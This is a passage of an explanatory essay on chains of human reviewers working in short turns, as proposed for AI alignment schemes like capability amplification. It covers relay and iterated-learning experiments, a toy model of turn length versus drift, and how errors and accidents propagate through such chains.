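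Wheel speed still rose at a similar rate in both sets of chains, because better knowledge of one factor made up for worse knowledge of the other. Derex and his collaborators warned that this was unlikely to hold for a problem with many factors, where understanding one better would hardly make up for misunderstanding the rest.

Another team disputes the finding about understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a partial replication that used longer tests of understanding and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. Understanding rose along with speed in that experiment. Derex's team has replied that it never denied that reasoning plays a role, and claims only that a technology's improvement is not necessarily tied to how well people understand it. Both teams found that the wheel got faster, but they disagree about why.

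### What resets cost when the time is equal

No one working alone in these experiments had the same total time as a chain. Two studies of tool-making games come closer to showing how much resets hurt performance.

In *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving*, Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan (2018) put 168 students into 42 chains of four and gave each student 25 minutes. The students combined items to discover tools, and the final aim was to build a totem pole. The six starting items allowed 209 combinations, only three of which produced anything. To make an axe, a student first had to discover a handle, a blade and a string. Later students inherited the recipes for every tool their predecessor had made, but had to remake the tools before they could use them.

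Students who went second made about 3.3 more tools than those who went first, and the gain got slightly smaller with each further handover. Remaking inherited tools took 8.2 minutes on average, about a third of the turn, and generally took longer for students who inherited more. This time is the overhead, so with t = 25 and o = 8.2, students had an average of 16.8 minutes left for new discoveries. They found about 0.18 new tools per minute, however many they had inherited, so a typical turn would yield about three new tools, compared with four or five if there were no overhead.

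The inheritance gave students a head start because they needed fewer guesses to remake a tool they had a recipe for. There was no sign that it helped them find a new tool in fewer guesses.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, made the comparison that the Relay Game lacked. They randomly assigned 570 people to different conditions on a task that also involved combining things to make discoveries. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Others worked in groups of two or four and could learn from one another throughout. The rest worked alone for as long as a whole chain, either in one session or in four 25-minute sessions on separate days.

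The people who came back on four separate days did better than those who worked straight through, which suggests that breaks are useful. They also did better than the chains, though their turns were just as short, so the length of a turn alone can't explain why the chains did worse. Unlike new members of a chain, the returning players could remember their earlier turns. Each new member had to learn a predecessor's discoveries, and Derex and colleagues note that people in such experiments usually pass on only part of what they have tried.

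Six of the 59 people in the winning condition dropped out between sessions, and if they were the least motivated, their absence may have raised the average. The others could think about the task overnight, so they may have spent more time on it than the schedule shows. The result is still fairly good evidence that people lose something when a stranger takes over. But a task about making discoveries doesn't measure value drift or attachment to one's own ideas, so it can show the drawbacks of a reset but not the benefits.

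Shlegeris had expected clashing programming styles to make relay much slower. In a chain of simulated copies, each reviewer would share the last one's vocabulary and habits, and might find the notes easier to follow than a stranger would. But a restored copy would still have forgotten the work, and none of these experiments can separate the loss due to forgetting from the loss due to changing people.

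### Briefing paid workers

People who hire online workers for complex jobs face the same difficulty. *Crowd sensemaking* is the use of many workers to piece together an explanation from scattered documents. According to *Dropping the Baton* (2019), it sometimes fails when one group hands its analysis directly to the next without supervision. Most earlier systems for beginners gave them well-defined parts of the problem or carefully prepared material, or had experts guide them. The results were a useful start but usually needed more work from whoever had commissioned them.

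A good briefing can be short. Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, compared several ways for someone who commissions a piece of writing to tell a paid worker what it needs, considering both the effort for the person giving the information and its value to the worker. Stating the biggest problem with the text was useful and took little effort for an early draft, while highlighting the passages that needed improvement was more useful for a later one.

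The person giving the briefing in that study knew what the text was for, but a reviewer in the middle of a chain knows only what is in the notes and what she has worked out that day, so she may misjudge what the biggest problem is. Still, the result is consistent with what the relay player said about ten-page documents. The next worker needs to know what to work on, and they may not learn that from a full history.

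### Feedback, and questions that give none

The chains that improved all got quick feedback from the task itself. A player who follows bad advice soon loses a life. A student can see how fast the wheel went, and someone combining items can see whether they make a tool. People can therefore reject a bad idea without knowing what is wrong with it. Relay players could run their code, but Project Euler could confirm only a finished answer, which might be many turns away.

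The Relay Game also had very short turns and problems that were hard to divide into steps a newcomer could complete, and these differences may also have mattered. No experiment here changed only the feedback, so its importance is an inference from comparing different tasks. Researchers could test it directly by rerunning the wheel experiment with half the chains unable to see their wheels' speeds.

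Questions about values have no score to check answers against. In the hospital example, a reviewer can't learn during their turn whether it is fair to count at most ten extra years of life for anyone. The hospital could try the rule and count the years of life it saved, but that wouldn't show whether years of life matter more than giving everyone an equal chance.

This makes the wheel experiment less encouraging than it first appears. The chains of students could improve without a good theory because they could keep the faster arrangement and drop the slower one. Ethical notes can't improve this way. They consist mostly of theories, and in the experiment inherited theories narrowed what people explored. A reviewer who reads that the real dispute is between saving years of life and giving everyone an equal chance may never ask whether patients who have waited longest have a special claim.

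Reviewers can create some feedback for themselves. They can look up facts, such as how long patients of different ages live after treatment. They can also include difficult cases in their notes, such as the disabled patient who always loses under a rule that counts years of life. Any later reviewer can test a new rule on that case in a few minutes, much as a relay player could have tested the program on 9876543210.

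The verdict on the disabled patient, however, depends on the reviewer's moral judgement, whereas the number of qualifying ten-digit numbers can be settled by arithmetic. If the same person starts afresh each morning, her judgement should stay fairly stable from day to day, but she will also repeat any mistake she is prone to. Seven different ethicists would be less likely to share one mistake, but they might not agree that the rule had failed the test.

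## How long should each turn be?

Designers of chains have chosen different turn lengths. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes, players of the Relay Game had 10, and Leake's Cindy has a day or perhaps a week. Nobody appears to have derived any of these figures. One of Ought's sample tasks is to read a book and explain why someone acted as they did, but a worker reading 250 words a minute would read only 3,750 words in her 15 minutes.

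Short turns lose a larger share of their time to overhead, and some ideas take longer than a short turn to grasp. Long turns give reviewers more time to tire, grow attached to a theory or drift in other ways. The best length is a compromise, and a little algebra shows what it depends on.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a question needs T hours of useful work, and each turn lasts t hours, of which c go to overhead. The chain then needs T/(t − c) turns.

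A reviewer is corrupted if her judgement has drifted so far that her notes would mislead the rest of the chain. The expected number of corruptions in a turn of length t is modelled as (t/τ)^k, which is close to the chance of corruption in that turn when it is small. The time τ (tau) measures how resilient people are. Someone who worked for τ hours without a reset would have a 63% chance of becoming corrupted. The exponent k, which no longer stands for the number of turns, sets how the risk changes during a turn. If k is 1, every hour is equally risky. If k is 2, the second half of a turn is three times as risky as the first.

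The expected number of corruptions in the whole chain is then:

E = T/(t − c) × (t/τ)^k

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−E), which is close to E when E is small.

Making each turn 1% longer raises the danger per turn by about k%. It also reduces the number of turns by about t/(t − c)%. Total risk is lowest where these effects cancel out, which happens when k = t/(t − c), or:

t = kc/(k − 1)

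Resets help only if k is above 1, meaning that danger rises with the time a reviewer has already spent. Otherwise risk keeps falling as turns get longer, so the best chain is one unbroken stretch. If k is 1, every hour is equally dangerous, so a thousand hours carry the same risk however they are divided, and resets only add overhead. If k is below 1, most of the danger comes early, perhaps because new reviewers fall for the first good argument they meet, and each reset repeats the most dangerous period.

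With T = 1,000 hours, c = 2 hours, τ = 1,000 hours and k = 2, the best turn lasts four hours and the chain needs 500 turns. Each turn has a corruption risk of (4/1,000)², or 0.0016%, so the total risk is about 0.8%. One person working for 1,000 hours without a reset would have a 63% chance of corruption. However, reviewers in the chain spend half of every turn reading and writing notes, so the work takes 2,000 hours.

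### Adding errors at the handover

So far the model treats handovers as harmless, although a reviewer might leave out a crucial condition or misread her predecessor. Suppose each turn ends with a handover that has a probability h of causing a serious error. With k = 2, the expected number of failures of either kind is:

F = T/(t − c) × ((t/τ)² + h)

The best turn length is now t = c + √(c² + hτ²). If h is 0.1%, that comes to about 34 hours, or a little over four eight-hour days, and the expected number of failures is about 0.07.

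| Turn length | Turns | Total hours | Expected corruptions | Expected failures, including handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 500 | 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.51 |
| 8 hours | 167 | 1,333 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| 34 hours | 31 | 1,063 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 1,020 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 hours, no resets | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The four-hour turn, which looked best before, now does much worse because its 500 handovers, each with a 0.1% risk of failure, produce 0.5 failures on average. Any turn between 20 and 60 hours keeps the expected number of failures below 0.08, so a designer with only rough estimates might still choose a reasonable length.

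Nobody has measured h for questions about values, and one error in a thousand handovers is probably optimistic for strangers working from written notes. If the rate is one in a hundred, the best turn length rises to about 102 hours and the expected number of failures rises to 0.2.

The value of τ matters even more. If τ were 1,000 hours, a doctoral student who spends several thousand hours on one question would almost certainly be corrupted, which seems too pessimistic, at least for ordinary academic work. If τ is 10,000 hours, an unbroken stretch of 1,000 hours has a 1% risk of corruption. The best chain, with turns of about 318 hours, reduces this to roughly 0.6%, which hardly seems worth the trouble. The case for short turns therefore depends on people being fairly fragile, and we cannot infer from the studies of isolation and group discussion how fragile they are over a thousand hours.

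The exponent, k, is just as uncertain. If k were 1.1 and handovers were harmless, the best chain would use 22-hour turns, and the expected number of corruptions would still be 0.75, compared with 1 for the person working alone.

### What the model takes for granted

The most generous assumption is that a reset removes all corruption, so every reviewer starts with no accumulated danger. But reviewers can pick up enthusiasm as well as information from the notes. If reading them leaves each new reviewer as vulnerable as someone who has already worked for 100 hours, the risk in a four-hour turn is (104² − 100²)/1000², or about 0.08%. That is 51 times the risk for a reviewer who starts with no accumulated danger. Over 500 turns, the chance of corruption rises from 0.8% to about 34%, even with perfect handovers.

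Another assumption in the model is that overhead stays the same as the notes grow. In the totem-pole experiment, students who inherited more tools generally needed longer to remake them. If each turn added just one minute to the overhead of the next, reviewers with four-hour turns would have no time left for new work after 120 turns, when they would have done about 121 of the 1,000 hours. A chain of 34-hour turns would lose only about eight hours to the added overhead. Untidy notes that add to overhead would therefore set back a long chain of short turns much more.

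The model's third simplification is to treat all useful hours as equally valuable, whoever works them and in whatever order. An hour at the end of a long day may be worth little, while the fifth day on a problem may be worth more than the first because the reviewer understands it by then. The model also counts every corruption as a failure, though a later reviewer might repair the damage.

Real reviewers have to be paid for the extra 1,000 hours that four-hour turns require. In a purely hypothetical chain nobody has to work those hours, so supporters can devote almost all of them to checking. Short turns are more practical if designers want to train an AI to predict the reviewers. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* pointed out that it is easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than in ten years. A thousand hours of recorded work contain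 6,000 ten-minute examples but only 125 eight-hour ones. This reason for choosing short turns is unrelated to how long people need to think well.

### Ideas that take longer than a turn

A reviewer who needs a week to understand an idea will not have a useful seventh of that understanding after one day. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano describes a problem that he says sounds hard. People who have never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach is for at least one of them to understand the theory, but there may be no notes that could teach it to her in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

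The model can represent a difficult idea as extra overhead. If every reviewer needs 100 hours to learn a theory before she can contribute, the overhead c rises from 2 hours to 102. With a handover risk of 0.1%, the best turn then lasts about 209 hours and the expected number of failures is 0.42, six times the earlier figure. Turns of 34 hours would never produce anything, because each reviewer's turn would end before she had finished learning the theory.

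Opinions differ on how common such ideas are. One participant in a discussion of Christiano's work compared short-lived reviewers to scientists whose careers last 30 minutes instead of 30 years. He thought a week might be enough if newcomers could absorb the earlier work in a day or two. With 16 hours of overhead, the model's made-up numbers give a best turn of about 51 hours, or six and a half working days, which is fairly close to his guess. Another participant feared that scientists would spend the whole week catching up and then vanish. He argued that people doing creative work need to remember which approaches they have tried and how promising each one looked, and that this is often hard to condense.

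Christiano replied that one person doesn't have to keep everything in mind. If, according to a theory, reality is the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He claimed that people can divide up anything they can state formally, including calculus, because intuition is only a faster way to reach what formal steps would also reach. He asked for examples of scientific understanding that could not be divided this way.

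Some questions clearly can be split into small parts. A supporter of his approach described someone choosing a home from hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in safety, price and other features. Copies of that person could each examine one feature of one neighbourhood, and others could compare the results. No copy would need long because no single comparison is hard. It is less clear that moral questions can be split this way. In the hospital example, reviewers could look up survival times separately, but somebody would still have to understand the arguments for saving more years and for equal chances well enough to weigh them against each other.

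A designer could also vary the length of turns. One reviewer might get a month to learn a difficult theory and explain what follows from it, while reviewers with one-day turns handle the rest. This concentrates the risk of drift in one person, whose work the others may be unable to check.

### Skills that nobody can write down

Notes can only carry what a reviewer can put into words. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Dai with an example about translation. A person has learned to translate from English to French by seeing many phrases alongside their translations. She may have no access to this skill except by using it, so she can't explain it or divide it into steps. She can easily translate "She could hardly bear it" when she sees the whole sentence, but a copy of her who gets only the word "bear" can't tell whether it means the animal.

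Christiano proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway, until the pieces are so small that the process has no knowledge of French left and can only suggest consulting a dictionary. He accepted this loss because he hoped that small pieces would also be too simple to manipulate anyone.

In a chain of one-day turns, the translator has time to read the whole sentence, and a reset does not take away her French, because she learned it before the first turn. But she loses any skill she acquires during the chain. Suppose the hospital's reviewers interview families affected by its rationing decisions. After two hundred interviews, a reviewer might begin to recognise which complaints reflect a real injustice, without being able to explain how. With one-day turns, each reviewer has time for perhaps six interviews and has to read summaries of the others. The hospital could recruit someone who already has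 that experience, but only if it knows in advance which experience will matter.

Dai added that following a request also depends on knowing what people usually mean by their words, how to model the person asking, and how to balance that person's values against the literal instruction. People can't fully explain how they do any of this. He expected reviewers who work only on small pieces to become too literal and to misread ambiguous questions without noticing the ambiguity. Christiano hoped they could make up for lost skills by consulting outside sources, including other people. Dai replied that this moves the trade-off elsewhere, because learning from people in large pieces risks corrupting them, while learning in small pieces leaves out much of what they know.

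### Can short turns match long deliberation?

More generally, this disagreement is about universality. Christiano asks whether enough copies of a limited reviewer could together become arbitrarily intelligent, or whether they would eventually get stuck. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally impossible for humans to understand. Bounded reflection has a lower standard to meet, because short-lived reviewers would only have to reach every sound conclusion that one person could reach by thinking for a very long time.

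*Capability amplification* includes a simple proof that a series of short turns sometimes can't replace one long turn. In the proof, a person's brain contains a random function f. Someone reads her a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and at the end she says 0 or 1. This is the only way to compute f. She can hear at most 28,800 digits in an eight-hour turn, so no number of eight-hour reviewers could find her answer to a string of 30,000. Splitting the string would not help, because her answers to the two halves are unrelated to her answer to the whole.

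Real skills are not random functions, and Christiano wrote that whether the obstruction is real depends on what the information is about. A commenter in another discussion suggested an example that is closer to reflection. Let s be everything in a person's mind that affects her thinking but that she can't report, x the material she thinks about, and y what she writes down. Each period of thought also changes s:

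(s′, y) = F(s, x)

Someone who keeps thinking starts the next day from s′, but after a reset the next reviewer has y and starts again from s. If later conclusions depend on s′, the chain of reviewers can't reproduce them. The commenter meant F to stand for human philosophical deliberation, and used a hash function so that nobody could find a shortcut.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that short turns can match long ones, but it also explains why someone might not want them to. An experienced thinker's s′ includes both her feel for a problem and her attachment to her own theory, and a reset removes both if neither appears in the notes. A defender of short turns could say that a conclusion nobody can support in writing is too risky to give to a powerful AI. That policy is reasonable, but the chain may then miss true conclusions, and the defender can no longer claim that many short turns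 are as good as one long deliberation.

Another critic of Christiano's approach doubted that the group's understanding would be useful even if it got the right answer. He imagined people who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra within their single day. He could not see how they would invent an advanced method for training neural networks, which requires calculus and has no everyday analogy, unless each of them followed rules that nobody understood. In that case, he thought, their good character would not affect how the group used the method.

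That objection is especially serious for bounded reflection, because the whole reason for using human reviewers is their judgement. Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning people can produce a result none of them would want, and that dividing the work would not do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expected even people with little time to eventually reach good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

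He also worried, in *Capability amplification*, that it might be impossible to learn what someone values by spending a single day with them, however clever the investigator, because the person might need much longer to reflect. He did not consider this a serious obstacle for an AI assistant, which could understand only the basics, stay under human control, and learn the details later. At worst, it would have to be very cautious in the meantime or risk doing something terrible. This defence does not work for a chain whose last notes fix an AI's goal permanently, because nobody can supply the details later. It works better if the reviewers use their last turn to recommend an AI that remains open to correction, as Leake allows Cindy to do.

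### Reviewers who only edit

Designers can influence overhead more easily than any other part of the trade-off. *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, is about alchemists who must spend years learning what earlier generations knew before they can add anything. They make progress with the help of redactors, who rewrite existing knowledge so that the next alchemists can learn it faster. The story inspired the suggestion that every nth player in the Relay Game should only reorganise the notes, and that these players should ideally be skilled at technical writing.

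Olah and Carter's essay *Research Debt* explains why such a job might be worthwhile in real research. The more effort someone puts into explaining an idea, the less effort others need to understand it. The essay argues that researchers have become used to mediocre explanations and treat the rare excellent one as a miracle instead of a sign that they could do better. In a chain of 500 turns, one good explanation could save time for hundreds of readers, but a reviewer has little reason to write it because her turn ends before anyone benefits.

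We can estimate when an editor is worth a turn. Suppose each turn lasts t hours and editing reduces overhead from c hours to c′. Without an editor, n turns provide n(t − c) hours of useful work. If an editor takes one of those turns, the rest provide (n − 1)(t − c′). For example, suppose turns last four hours and editing reduces overhead from two hours to one. If every fifth reviewer edits, five turns provide 12 hours of useful work, compared with 10 without an editor. If every third reviewer edits, three turns provide six hours either way.

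With 34-hour turns, the same saving isn't worth a whole turn, because four reviewers and an editor would do 132 hours of productive work, while five reviewers without an editor would do 160. Editors therefore help most when turns are short, and in a chain of long turns they should get shorter turns than everybody else. They could help more than calculated here if the notes keep growing, or if reading them takes the whole turn, as it sometimes did in the Relay Game.

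An editor might also make a difficult idea quicker to learn. If a better explanation reduces the time needed to learn a theory from 12 hours to five, a reviewer with an eight-hour day has time to learn it and use it. But explanation only helps with knowledge that somebody can put into words. Editing would not turn the translator's feel for French into written instructions. An editor who has never worked on the problem may also delete a sentence the argument depends on.

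## What happens to findings and errors as they pass down the chain?

Editors who delete a vital sentence and reviewers who misread one usually mean no harm, so even a chain of honest, careful people can lose what its first reviewer discovered. It can also preserve a mistake for a long time, as the 41-person relay did with one faulty line of code.

Psychologists study this kind of transmission as iterated learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry describes a basic cycle in which a person observes someone else's behaviour, forms an idea of what lies behind it, and then produces her own behaviour for the next person to observe.

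### Why a chain can return to where it started

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where this cycle leads if everyone reasons by the rules of probability. They studied language, which each generation learns from the one before, but the proof works for any kind of belief.

Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possible answer before she sees any evidence. She sees only what the previous learner produced, and uses it to update the prior to a posterior. She then picks one answer at random in proportion to the posterior, so she has a 70% chance of picking an answer she considers 70% likely. If all learners share the same prior, then as the chain gets longer, the probability that the last learner holds a given answer approaches that answer's prior probability, whatever the first learner knew.

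Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and B is correct. Every reviewer starts out giving A a probability of 0.8. The first reviewer nevertheless finds B and writes it down. Each later reviewer sees only her predecessor's answer, misreads it 10% of the time, and allows for that risk when she updates. If she reads "B", the probability she gives to A is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308

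If she reads "A", it is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. The chance that the answer changes at a handover depends on what she reads and what she then picks:

B to A: 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.374

A to B: 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 ≈ 0.094

The correct answer is about four times as likely to be lost at a handover as the wrong one.

| Handovers | Chance of B if the first reviewer found B | Chance of B if the first reviewer found A |
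|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

After five handovers, it hardly matters whether the first reviewer was right. The 23% figure overstates how well B survives, because only about 10% of chains kept B at every step. The rest of the 23% lost B and came back to it by chance.

The figures settle at 20% because the two kinds of change then balance. If 80% of chains are at A and 20% at B, about 7.5% of all chains switch from A to B at each handover and the same number switch back. The general proof has the same structure. If learners' answers already follow the prior P(h), the notes d that they write occur with the frequency P(d) that their successors expect, and so:

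Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

The next learners' answers therefore follow the prior too. Chains that start with a different distribution of answers also converge to the prior, as long as any answer can eventually be replaced by any other.

Clearer notes only slow this decline. If reviewers misread 1% of answers instead of 10%, the chance of B falls to 23% after about 50 handovers.

### Which assumption does the damage

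The damage happens because each reviewer sees only her predecessor's answer. Every reviewer applies the same prior again, while the first reviewer's evidence is counted only once. The third reviewer weighs the second's note against her own lean toward A, although the second reviewer already included that lean in her answer.

The shared prior also matters because it determines where the chain ends up. For languages, the assumption that every learner has the same prior is a simplification, but it would be exactly true in a chain of restored copies. Every version of Leake's Cindy starts the day with the same opinions, so if each left only a conclusion for the next, thousands of days of work could end with the opinions she started with.

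This would also undo some value drift. If one Cindy argued herself into a monstrous view and left only the conclusion in her notes, later Cindys would tend to return to what they believed before. Short notes therefore make both good and bad new ideas less likely to last, so a designer who wants to keep the discoveries has to accept some risk of keeping the drift.

The example assumes that a reviewer who considers B 69% likely would write down A almost a third of the time. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in experiments often match their choices to probabilities this way, but they also analyse learners who always choose the most likely answer. In the example, such reviewers would copy what they read. About 66% of chains would have the correct answer after five handovers, and the share would fall towards 50% as misreadings accumulated. If reviewers misread more than 20% of notes,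 they would trust the prior over any note they received, so B would disappear at the first handover and never return.

Vague notes make matters worse for these reviewers. Suppose one note in five fits both answers equally well, and reviewers still misread 10% of the rest. A reviewer with a vague note picks A because the prior favors it. In the long run, 78% of chains are at A, whether the prior for A is 0.51 or 0.89. A group with a very slight shared lean can therefore become as one-sided as a group with a strong one.

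### Passing on the evidence

A simple remedy is to let every reviewer read the first reviewer's note directly, so that nobody depends on a copy of a copy. In the original example, each later reviewer who uses only that note has a 63% chance of answering B, no matter how many handovers have taken place.

Passing on the evidence behind the answer helps more. Suppose the first reviewer found three independent facts, each nine times as likely if B is right as if A is. Together they favour B by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. The prior favours A by 4 to 1, so a reviewer who sees all three facts gives B a probability of about 99.5%, wherever she is in the chain, provided she reads them correctly.

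Earlier notes are less useful if they contain only endorsements. Suppose the first reviewer misreads one fact and reports B, and the next two agree because they trust her. If the fourth reviewer treats these as three independent findings, she will also give B a probability of 99.5%, although all the support comes from one misreading. Each note should therefore state whether its author checked the evidence or relied on someone else's word.

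If the notes keep growing, reading them eventually takes up a reviewer's whole turn. A long chain therefore needs a summary for daily use and an archive that nobody may edit. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of checking a given claim in the summary against the archive, a copying mistake lasts about ten turns on average instead of becoming permanent.

*Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work by Beppu and Griffiths on chains whose members also receive fresh evidence from the world. In one version, each learner received real examples mixed with ones her predecessor had made up, and could not tell them apart. Learners at the end of these chains did no better than someone who had seen only their own real examples. In the other version, each learner received the probabilities her predecessor assigned to all the hypotheses. This is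 equivalent to receiving all the evidence anyone earlier had seen, so the chain eventually finds the truth even if each learner adds very little.

Most real notes fall between these two. Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case with 927 online recruits in 45 chains. Participants judged which of eight blocks were "blickets", a made-up category that depended on shape, colour and stripe. Each person saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% for other blocks. Everyone except the first person in a chain also saw how the previous person had sorted all eight blocks, but not why. The chains were 30, 15 or 10 people long, respectively, so the total number of tests was the same in every chain.

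People generally made fewer errors after the first few handovers, but in most conditions the improvement then levelled off. The chains with two tests per person included 60 tests in all, far more than needed to sort eight blocks, but later people could not combine the results because they saw only the previous person's verdict. A reviewer who receives a recommendation without the reasons for it is in a fairly similar position.

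Each person also kept getting new evidence from the blicket machine. Reviewers in a chain on a question of values get less new evidence, because they judge whether a rule is fair mostly by the moral outlook they began with.

### Chains of students and a line on a screen

Psychologists have tested whether people behave like the learners in the theorem. They gave 288 undergraduates in Louisiana a task in which the length of a horizontal bar determined the correct height of a vertical one. Each student guessed the height for 50 horizontal bars and saw the correct height after each guess. The student then made 50 more guesses without correction, and the next student was taught these guesses as the correct heights. None of the students knew that their guesses would teach someone else.

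There were 32 chains of nine students, with eight chains for each of four starting rules. The first student in a chain learned that height rises steadily with length, that it falls steadily, that it follows a U-shape, or that the two are paired at random. Earlier research found that people learn steadily rising relationships most easily, so a rising relationship was the expected prior.

By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, three on a falling line, and one had not settled. At least five of the eight chains that began with a falling line ended with a rising one within nine students, even though all eight had passed on a falling line at least once.

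This is good evidence that shared expectations can overwhelm what people were taught. But the students couldn't leave notes, and a single sentence, "longer bars go with shorter ones", would probably have preserved the falling line. The experiment is therefore a better model of skills that reviewers can only show by example, such as translating or recognizing genuine complaints, than of findings they can state.

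### Risk information passed by conversation

In a second experiment, people could say whatever they liked. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people passed on information about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about its benefits and suspected harms. With the screen switched off, that person then discussed the subject with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The conversations had no time limit. The 15 chains had 7 to 12 people each, and the analysis covered the first ten people in each chain.

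The researchers sorted what people said into 61 possible pieces of information. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30. The second passed on 13 of these, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, and two of those reached the end. Across all chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each handover, so about three more handovers would remove half of what remained.

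The chains also lost different information. On average, 53% of the pieces of information mentioned in one chain were missing from another at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. By then, one chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage.

Participants' attitudes were more consistent than the facts they passed on. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the conversations became more negative down the chain. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved slightly less than halfway towards the attitude they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues compare this with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit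 their own culture.

In computer simulations based on these findings, a balanced message passed among people with a slight shared bias often became extreme after 50 handovers. Even among neutral people, a balanced message could become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, because early chance changes influenced everyone later in the chain. In Griffiths and Kalish's result, by contrast, a chain returns to the prior and goes no further. The simulated people let the message change their opinion and then slanted the next message to match, so a slant could grow as the message was passed on.

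The researchers could not directly measure what participants had thought of triclosan beforehand, since almost nobody had heard of it, so they asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. The participants spoke from memory and had no instructions to preserve anything, so written notes should lose much less than 20% per handover. But reviewers who summarise a long archive also choose what to keep, and they may choose as the participants did. A summary of the hospital debate could gradually lose every point in favour of equal chances without anyone deciding to remove them.

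### Accidents

Other failures come from accidents rather than from what people believe. One reader of Leake's proposal imagined that, millions of turns into the chain, a truck hits Cindy while she is out for a walk. She never returns an answer, so the next Cindy has no file to read. The same reader imagined Cindy dropping a coffee cup on the keyboard late in the chain. The cup types random characters, and the AI interprets them as a mathematical command and spends the rest of its existence maximising whatever they specify.

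Such events are rare on any given day, but the chain may contain a great many days. If the chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per turn, the chance of at least one is about 1% over 10,000 turns and 63% over a million. The rate and the numbers of turns are invented, but the calculation shows why a danger that people ignore in ordinary life could matter here.

The reader suggested that a missing answer might be repaired by writing "attempt 2" at the top of the file and running the day again. The extra words matter because, if the hypothetical day is fully determined by its starting conditions, an exact rerun would send Cindy under the same truck. A different file might make her stop to think at her desk and leave five minutes later.

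Leake replied that the process could ask 1,000 Cindys 1,000 slightly different versions of the question at each step. A filter, perhaps a neural network, would ignore missing or garbled output and pass the rest on. The chain would depend on a small number of Cindys only at the start, when few days have passed and an accident is still unlikely.

A filter can easily recognise a missing file or a page of random characters. A small slip that leaves the answer readable is more dangerous. If Cindy accidentally types a minus sign in front of her finished goal, the formula still works but gives the highest scores to the actions she considered worst. Nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake, so a filter could catch it only by comparing the answer with those of other Cindys, who are very unlikely to have made the same slip.

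### What parallel chains can and can't correct

Comparing chains is very effective against errors of this kind. If three chains work on the same question and each has an independent 1% chance of an accident that changes its answer, the chance that at least two are affected is about 0.03%. A majority vote therefore reduces the risk more than thirtyfold. If each chain instead has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time.

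The same vote does harm if most chains are likely to be wrong. In the A/B example, a single chain that began with the correct answer, B, has a 23% chance of still giving it after five handovers. If five such chains vote, the chance that B wins falls to about 9%, and with more chains it would approach zero. All the reviewers lean towards A, so the chains make the same mistake even though they never communicate.

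Agreement between separate chains can therefore mislead an observer who does not know the right answer. After many handovers, two of these chains would agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those agreements would be on A. Starting a second chain from blank notes can reveal an effect of order, but not that the reviewers have returned to an opinion they shared from the beginning.

A filter may have a similar effect within each turn. Suppose that 1,000 Cindys work on a hard question, 990 of them give the obvious answer, and ten notice a flaw in it. A filter that looks for typical answers would discard those ten along with answers spoiled by accidents such as spilled coffee. It would have to distinguish rare insights from rare accidents, which is harder than recognising garbled text. A safer filter would remove only unreadable answers and pass on a short list of disagreements so the next Cindys can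 examine the reasons, though reading the list would take time.

Designers also have to decide how often to compare the chains' notes. If three reviewers read each note independently and go with the majority, a 10% misreading rate falls to 2.8%, so fewer errors get into the notes. But if all the chains then continue from the same agreed text, they are no longer independent, and any mistake the comparison missed ends up in all of them. Chains kept separate until the end accumulate more errors, but the errors differ from chain to chain. A designer with enough reviewers could compare notes often within a few groups and keep the groups apart until the last turn.

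Errors that all reviewers share need a different remedy, because adding more copies doesn't remove them. If there is a 5% chance that all reviewers share a blind spot on a question, the chance of failure is at least 5%, even with a million chains. Rewording the question slightly doesn't change what Cindy knows, what she values, or which journal articles she can find that day. Recording her on several days, as Leake has suggested, would at least vary her mood and what she had recently read. Including other people would add more variation, provided they don't all lean the same way from the start.

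But people who disagree at the start may still disagree at the end. If seven chains led by different ethicists recommend seven different rules for the hospital, a vote among them measures how common each outlook was among the people chosen. The designer would have learned that the answer depends on who reflects, which she could not have learned from copies of a single person, but she would still need a way to choose a rule.

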